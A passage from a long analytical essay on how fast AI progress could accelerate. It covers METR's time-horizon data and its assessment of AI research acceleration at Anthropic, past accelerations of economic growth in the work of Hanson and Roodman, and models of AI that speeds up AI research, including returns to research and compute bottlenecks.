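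The test also has too few long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that 66 of the 170 tasks in the earlier suite take people less than half a minute and only seven, all in AI research, take at least eight hours. Most of the others belong to a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions that developers may have included in training data. The January update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, but the models soon caught up. In May METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

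*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update on public models, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A further acceleration could now go unnoticed on the time horizon chart, so not seeing one there is very weak evidence that none has occurred.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

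More recent evidence comes from one developer's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included interviews with about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

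The blogger Zvi reproduces long passages of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to these passages, METR examined data including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, computing power, headcount and internal surveys. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it also covers models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed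 up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October.

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Under other assumptions about task difficulty, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. The 2.8 at the top of the interval is therefore not, on its own, a reliable upper limit on the present pace.

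METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team, but not all, held this view. The result went against METR's expectations. A German translation of the assessment, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's argument that a clear acceleration would be surprising because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power mean that other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

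METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right and the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps them do research and rarely makes important contributions entirely by itself.

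The interviews also give reasons to doubt the 80%. Brinsa reports that one employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight. People who write code faster may still have to wait for the same training run, so a 12-fold speed-up for individuals doesn't imply a 12-fold speed-up for the company.

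Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, what METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

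METR also discloses possible conflicts of interest. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Outsiders therefore can't verify the judgement of "about twice", or METR's view that no major bottleneck is in sight for the next year.

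### A jump, a late arrival or an acceleration

Before METR's assessment, most of the evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic calculated that the model scored 5.8 AECI points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the same trend.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave several reasons not to treat Mythos as strong evidence of an acceleration. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. An unusually large increase in training compute brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Todd proposed testing whether Mythos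 really represented six months of progress in two by checking whether its 80% time horizon was around six hours. METR's chart later showed a time horizon of about four hours.

The unreleased models make a pure jump less plausible. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would be roughly 14 points above its old trend after a year, and the jump at Mythos accounts for less than half of that. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a combination of a jump at Mythos and a subsequent slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. This would still be an acceleration, but extrapolating from it predicts less progress in the coming years than using 1.9.

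In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more far-reaching explanation, based on splitting the ECI record by company. The 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then held most of the records. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, and the industry's best score is not rising four times as fast as at first. Anthropic's break may therefore be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 break, because agents weren't good enough at the time.

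METR's data are compatible with part of this. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one way it might be overestimating the acceleration. Anthropic's models now gain about 29 AECI points a year on METR's trend line, up from about 15. If the company's normal pace had been 20 points a year, the acceleration would be 1.45 instead of 1.9.

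Another objection is that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano for this finding. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not hiring or the computing power used for experiments. The cause matters for forecasting because spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely, whereas AI's help with research might become more effective with each model. Whether that feedback loop can sustain itself is a separate question.

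### Benchmarks and real research tasks

All these accelerations are on tasks that a computer can check, which developers can use directly in reinforcement learning. Models may therefore improve at them much faster than at work where good answers are hard to identify. Epoch's analysts give this warning about their own result, and METR says it is unsure how the acceleration carries over to less clearly specified work. In its January note, METR reported that time horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

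In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark results with AI's performance on actual work inside two companies. OpenAI published its success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths in September 2026 and updated them in November, and Google DeepMind released similar data for a single period. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates derived from ECI scores and METR's chart were about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

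Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. That would leave about a three- or fourfold gap, which messy instructions and incomplete information could plausibly explain.

A constant gap would have little bearing on acceleration. If real horizons were always 33 times shorter, they would double just as often and reach any given length about five doublings later. The more important claim is that the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

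This is the strongest evidence against a general acceleration, but it has weaknesses. It spans only about four months. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they give better models harder work, success rates can stay flat while ability rises. The comparison covers OpenAI and Google, whereas METR's finding is about Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed data. METR also mentions signs that the AECI has at times understated how much the practical effects of Anthropic's models have grown.

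### What limits the record can support

The ECI record starts in March 2022 if we include the GPT-3.5 result that Epoch added for its study. In the 4.7 years since then, the industry's best score has accelerated once, by about a factor of two. With the Poisson method, one event in 4.7 years gives a 95% upper limit of 4.74/4.7, or about one event a year, so the chance of another such acceleration within the next year could be as high as 64%. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 32%. If we count Anthropic's acceleration as a second event, these figures rise to 74% and 44%.

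The record alone can't support a low limit on the chance that the pace doubles again. It does rule out one common argument for a low limit, that AI progress has always kept to one steady trend. A larger event, such as Event A's gain of 42 ECI points in twelve months, is harder to assess. Anthropic's current pace of 29 points a year on the AECI is well below that threshold, but three times its old rate, which wouldn't surprise METR, would be about 46 points a year. The AECI is not identical to the ECI, so this doesn't show that Event A has nearly happened, but the gap may be smaller than the public trend of 14 points a year suggests.

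Public data also arrive late. Brinsa recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

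Suppose a company's pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and it releases each model three months after finishing it. With the noise in the earlier example, outsiders need another six months of records to recognise the change. After those nine months, the company's best internal model is about 11 points above the old trend.

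## Using past accelerations of economic growth

AI's record covers only a few years, whereas estimates of world economic output go back to prehistory and include at least two lasting accelerations. Output took roughly 900 years to double in the farming era, but only 19 years between 2000 and 2019. If growth sped up by the same factor again, output could double within a year, as in Event B. But two or three cases are a weak basis for predicting how large the next acceleration would be or when it would come.

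### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides economic history into growth modes, in each of which output doubles at a steady interval. He took the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones, and fitted curves to 54 data points between two million BC and 2000. His preferred model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

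output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The parameter a sets how abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode, from very gradually when a is close to 0 to abruptly when it is large. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
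|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC (start of data) | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, this was the middle of a long transition, after which output would grow by about 12% a year.

Hanson added a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, and foraging economies doubled about 150 times as fast. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by one of these three ratios, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Doubling every two weeks, it would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In the final version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days within the next century.

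A plain sum of four exponential curves fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the industrial era into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, so some of the ratios between successive doubling times are much smaller. The next mode's doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to four years.

### Predicting from two ratios

Two ratios, even ones as similar as 246 and 144, are weak evidence about a third. If the logarithms of such speed-ups follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the 95% prediction range for the next ratio runs from about 0.5 to about 68,000. The lower bound would mean a new mode that grows half as fast as industry, and the upper bound would mean an economy that doubles every 49 minutes.

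Even this range depends on the fitted 6.3-year doubling time. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson notes that with the observed 15-year doubling time, industry grows only about 60 times as fast as farming. Replacing 144 with 60 gives a range from a 46,000-fold slowdown to a 670-million-fold speed-up. Including the brain ratio narrows the original range to between about 40 and 760, but Hanson acknowledges that brain growth is not directly comparable with output growth.

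Hanson's dates for the next transition are no firmer. He assumed that the economy would grow as much under industry as it had under one of the earlier modes, which gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on the mode. The first two had already passed. A slightly different way of counting growth gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. When he refitted the model to data up to 1900, the date at which industry becomes dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060.

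The model's fitted values imply that output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. De Long's estimates include an extra allowance for better and more varied goods, which could explain part of the gap.

### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the whole history with one process. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses a series that starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his model, the growth rate of output Y is

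s × Y^B + δ,

plus random shocks, where s is a constant and δ allows for depreciation. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

Roodman (2020) estimates B at 0.55 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. At this value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. Because doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into about three times the length of the first. Output therefore follows a hyperbola, like the curve that predicted infinitely large warships in 1869.

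The shocks make the date of infinite output uncertain. In one set of twenty simulated histories, one economy takes off by 3000 BC and others still have not by AD 5000. From the 2019 level, the fitted model gives only a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped the randomness would make this avoidable. The median date is 2047, though it depends on the data. The 95% confidence range of 16 years either way reflects uncertainty about the median, not the spread of possible dates.

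| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with older estimates lowered or raised | 2050 or 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 1 million BC, mostly one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output from 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| The same period, with De Long's estimates | 2022 |

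Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow enormously or collapse.

His own tests show where the model fails. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data. After 1960 the error reversed, and growth fell further and further behind the model's predictions. Without shocks, a curve that becomes infinite in 2047 requires growth of 6% to 7% a year in 2019, but growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. The predicted date also keeps receding, and nineteen more years of data moved the median from 2031 to 2047.

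### Ancient data and the shape of the curve

Ben Garfinkel makes the strongest criticism of the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He finds very little evidence for it and calls most premodern data extremely unreliable. Many of the population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Since most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, early output estimates are largely population estimates multiplied by a constant. Roodman uses error margins of 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and still 25% for 1700.

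One of Hanson's two oldest data points probably contains a simple mistake. He assumed about 500,000 people in 750,000 BC, but Roodman found that multiplying the area by the population density in the original source gives 9.65 million, which would be more than twice the population in 10,000 BC.

When Roodman tried lower and higher ancient estimates, his median date moved by only a few years. But he shifted all the old figures in the same direction, so we can learn little from these tests about the effect of errors that change the shape of the curve.

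Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola. A regression in the comments on his post used population data up to 1700 and put the exponent B between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. Another commenter replied with a rough calculation that growth must have sped up well before industry. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, which is far too much. But this argument depends on the population figure for AD 1 being about right. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more believable.

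In the same discussion, Roodman accepted that growth may have come in steps, and that the steps may all be in the past. But he pointed out that steps don't rule out runaway growth. If Hanson's next mode doubled output every few weeks, the one after it might arrive within days. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise argues that explosive growth this century would remain plausible even if past growth came in steps, though the case for it would be somewhat weaker.

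### Population and the case for explosive growth

The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The last step no longer holds, because richer families now have fewer children. World population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When Roodman fits his model to population data that include the recent slowdown, the median date for reaching infinity is 2175. A conventional forecast is that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because there are fewer births and poor countries have less room to catch up.

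AI could restore the link if machines replaced workers, because companies can spend output on building more machines. Davidson examined this possibility in another report for Open Philanthropy. According to Cold Takes, most mainstream growth models imply that fully automating research and the production of goods would lead to explosive growth. Growth would start to speed up earlier if automation advanced faster than it has historically.

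In these models, doubling both the workforce and the capital stock doubles output. If technology also doubles, output quadruples, which leaves more to invest in all three.

A common objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman represents this with an exponent, estimated at about −3 from US data for 1930 to 2015, which means that each doubling of technology makes a dollar of research an eighth as productive. His illustrative model remains unstable while the exponent is above −9, so this objection alone does not rule out explosive growth. Natural resources are a more serious constraint. When he let economic activity deplete them, output shot up and then fell to zero. His models also assume fixed investment rates, although people might save and spend differently in such an economy.

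Recent research casts doubt on whether a higher level of technology speeds up progress at all. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital. It finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. The growth rate therefore falls as productivity rises, which is the opposite of Roodman's pattern. But *Additive Growth*, an earlier version by Philippon from 2023, found that the yearly gain itself had stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

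Roodman argues that economists lack a natural theory of why growth has been so steady for two centuries, and that this steadiness could therefore be temporary. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) offers such a theory, in which a constant number of new products arrive each year and stable growth doesn't depend on exactly the right parameter values. However, none of this work includes observations of an economy in which machines do the research.

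### From past accelerations to a yearly chance

Growth averaged about 0.08% a year in Hanson's farming era. A forecaster who used that era's fluctuations to set an upper limit on future growth would almost certainly have excluded the 3.7% a year of the early 21st century. A limit fitted only to the past hundred years has the same weakness, because it accounts for variation within one growth regime but not for the chance of leaving it.

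Estimating a yearly probability would require the number of past accelerations and the number of years in which one could have occurred, and both are open to dispute. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled at least four times as fast as ever before, a test much like Christiano's for a fast takeoff. It found two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC and the other between 4000 and 3000 BC, but the Industrial Revolution did not meet the threshold.

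If we nevertheless count farming and industry as two events, the Poisson method gives very different limits depending on which exposure we use. Output has doubled about 24 times since two million years ago, when 10,000 early humans lived at subsistence, and the latest doubling took 19 years. In the last row, we count Philippon's steps of 1830 and 1930 as the events and measure exposure from his 1650 step.

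| Events | Exposure | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 2 million calendar years | 0.0003% |
| Farming and industry | 24 doublings of output, at 19 years per doubling | 1.4% |
| Productivity steps of 1830 and 1930 | 376 calendar years | 1.7% |

The first two limits differ by a factor of more than 4,000, although they use the same two events. One commenter on Garfinkel's post favours something like the second, with a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling, adjusted downwards for the recent decades of slow growth. All three limits are below 2%, the level at which the ministry could drop its preparations. But they assume that the chance per year or per doubling stays the same when AI systems take over research, and the case for explosive growth is that this chance would change.

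## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

No past economy had machines that did its research, so forecasters have to model what would happen if AI took over AI research. Better AI adds to research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort to find. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI research is fully automated, progress speeds up when r is above 1. Some estimates of r from past data are above 1 and others are below it.

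### The basic model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define software efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. In the standard model, the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(−β) × S^λ,

where S is research input. The exponent λ measures how much additional research helps. If λ is 1, twice as much research improves software twice as fast, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant research input, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

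As long as people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy equipment. Once AI does all of it, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If λ is 0.4, then r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. Ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, take 3.7 years if r is 1.2 and 7.0 years if r is 0.8, compared with five years if the growth rate stays constant.

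When r is 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after seven and a half years. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite only if the time needed for each round of improvement approaches zero. A minimum time per round therefore rules out infinite growth, but it doesn't give a useful upper limit. If building a new model always takes at least two months, there can be at most six rounds in a year, but if those six models improved efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the total gain would still be two-million-fold.

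*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, and finds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. With r at 1.2 in the example above, the growth rate takes nearly two years to rise by 30%. Steady growth so far is therefore weak evidence that a loop is below the threshold for self-amplification.

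### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and running more copies of a model does not produce more chips. Suppose research input combines labour N and experimental compute E as N^w × E^(1−w), where w is labour's share. If N grows with A but E stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(wλ−β), so the loop speeds up only if r is above 1/w. This means r must exceed 2 if labour's share is one half, or 3 if it is one third. If a company spends its budget efficiently, w equals labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models.

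The threshold falls again if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that this has happened in the past, because better algorithms made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If the number of useful experiments per chip grows as fast as A, the threshold returns to 1.

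It may not grow that fast, because improving the largest models may require ever larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute. If σ is 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so additional researchers achieve nothing without more compute. The formula with N and E above corresponds to σ = 1.

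In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu estimate that research labour and compute are strong substitutes, so compute need not limit how much AI speeds up AI research. When they account for the growing compute demands of frontier experiments, they estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) close to 0, meaning that neither input can readily replace the other. They had little data on wages and research compute, and hope to resolve the question with randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

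People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity when AI can do only a share α of the tasks. Even with unlimited compute, capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the amount of human labour and σ, here between 0 and 1, measures how well one research task can stand in for another. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, automating 90% raises it at most a hundredfold, and automating 99% at most ten-thousandfold. As σ approaches 0, these limits fall to 2, 10 and 100.

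A planner could turn this into a limit on the pace of progress. With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research capacity speeds up software progress tenfold at first, and less as ideas get harder to find. But the planner would need good reason to think that people will keep doing at least 10% of the tasks, because the limit rises steeply as the last tasks are automated. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

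### Estimating r from past research

When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research input exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, so

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of S.

This makes r easy to confuse with a better-known finding by Bloom and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 survey of estimation methods suggests the same for software. These results mean that β is above 0, but they don't imply that r is below 1. For example, if a technology improves by 20% a year while research input grows by 10% a year, each unit of research contributes less every year, but r is about 2.

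For AI, the growth rates are in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. Some cover only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, while others cover the whole process of building a model. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table shows the value of r for each combination.

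| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research input doubles every year | r if it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Eth and Davidson think software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they estimated their own model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with Bloom's industries, that alone does not put r below 1.

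The growth of research input is also uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that compute was a significant part of its research effort, input grew much faster than the table assumes, and r is lower.

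A further problem is that software and compute improved together. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that better algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this, a model's ability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms make no difference until somebody trains with more compute. An estimate of r from years in which compute grew rapidly could then be far too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

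### From uncertain inputs to a tail probability

Since nobody knows r, forecasters run their models many times. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input from a range the forecaster considers plausible, then calculates how much progress follows. The tail probability is the share of runs in which progress exceeds a threshold.

A very small version shows what drives the result. Suppose software efficiency triples every year before automation, β is 0.5, and automating all research immediately multiplies the pace by s. The progress in the first year, measured in years at the old pace, is

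−ln(1 − k × s) / k, with k = (λ − β) × ln 3.

When r is exactly 1, k is 0 and the answer is s. When k × s is 1 or more, efficiency becomes infinite by the end of the year.

| Initial speed-up (s) | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5 | 7.3 | Infinite |
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 10 | Infinite | Infinite |

A forecaster who considers r equally likely to be 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and the three speed-ups equally likely, has nine possible outcomes. Six of them (67%) bring more than three years of progress in the first year, and one (11%) brings more than ten. Another forecaster, who is less sure about r, uses 0.6, 1 and 1.4 instead. The average r and the chance of more than three years stay the same, but the chance of more than ten years doubles to 22%. A tail probability from a simulation therefore depends partly on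 how much uncertainty the forecaster assigns to the inputs.

Software efficiency must have a limit, which also caps the infinite values. If software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was before automation, only 8.4 years of progress at the old pace remain, and the chance of more than ten years of progress falls to zero for both forecasters. If the limit is a millionfold, 12.6 years remain and neither forecaster's probabilities change.

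Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. With a fivefold initial speed-up and an r of 0.6, the first year brings 3.4 years of progress, because the initial speed-up fades gradually. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum with a similar result of about 3.5 years for an r of 0.7. Showing that r is probably below 1 therefore bounds the chance of a runaway loop without bounding the chance of several years of progress in a single year.

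### Forethought's simulation and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, carried out the full version of this exercise for the research group Forethought. Their main inputs are the initial speed-up from automating AI research, the remaining distance to the limits of software, the diminishing returns to running more AI researchers in parallel, and r. Assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

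They count years of total progress, from software and compute together, although in their scenario all of the gain comes from software. This requires much more software progress than the small example does. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year in software efficiency and four- to fivefold a year in training compute, which multiply to at least twelvefold a year. To match ten such years, software alone would have to become more than 60 billion times as efficient. The 20% depends at least as much on whether that is physically possible as on the value of r.

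Davidson and Houlden based their limits on interviews about how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a reply on LessWrong, Davidson calls these estimates "especially speculative". He accepts that a much wider range would be fair and would put more probability on very large explosions. The 20% is therefore his and Houlden's best guess, and an upper bound would have to be higher.

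The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as a separate factor. Taste matters for the upper tail because it offers a way around the compute bottleneck. An AI system that picks experiments twice as informative gets twice as much out of the same chips. The model forecasts a series of milestones that, as Zvi describes them in *Quickly, There's No Time*, include AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do all digital tasks. How quickly AI gets from the first to the second depends heavily on how fast its taste improves, and there is even less data on that than on r.

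Feedback loops through the rest of the economy are another route to very rapid progress, because AI profits pay for more chips. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so the economic loops matter more for a limit covering a decade than for one covering a year.

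### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

Forethought's simulation starts after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the present loop, in which people and AI systems work together, could already keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. They define the strength of the loop as the product of three quantities:

- r
- the gain in ability from a given improvement in software efficiency
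- the gain in research effort from a given improvement in ability

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1.

They set r to 1, assuming that software efficiency and research input both triple every year. Epoch's data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to increase it by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

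There is almost no direct evidence on this last quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from what engineers report. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which would make the strength of the loop a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If it is, the loop is weaker than this.

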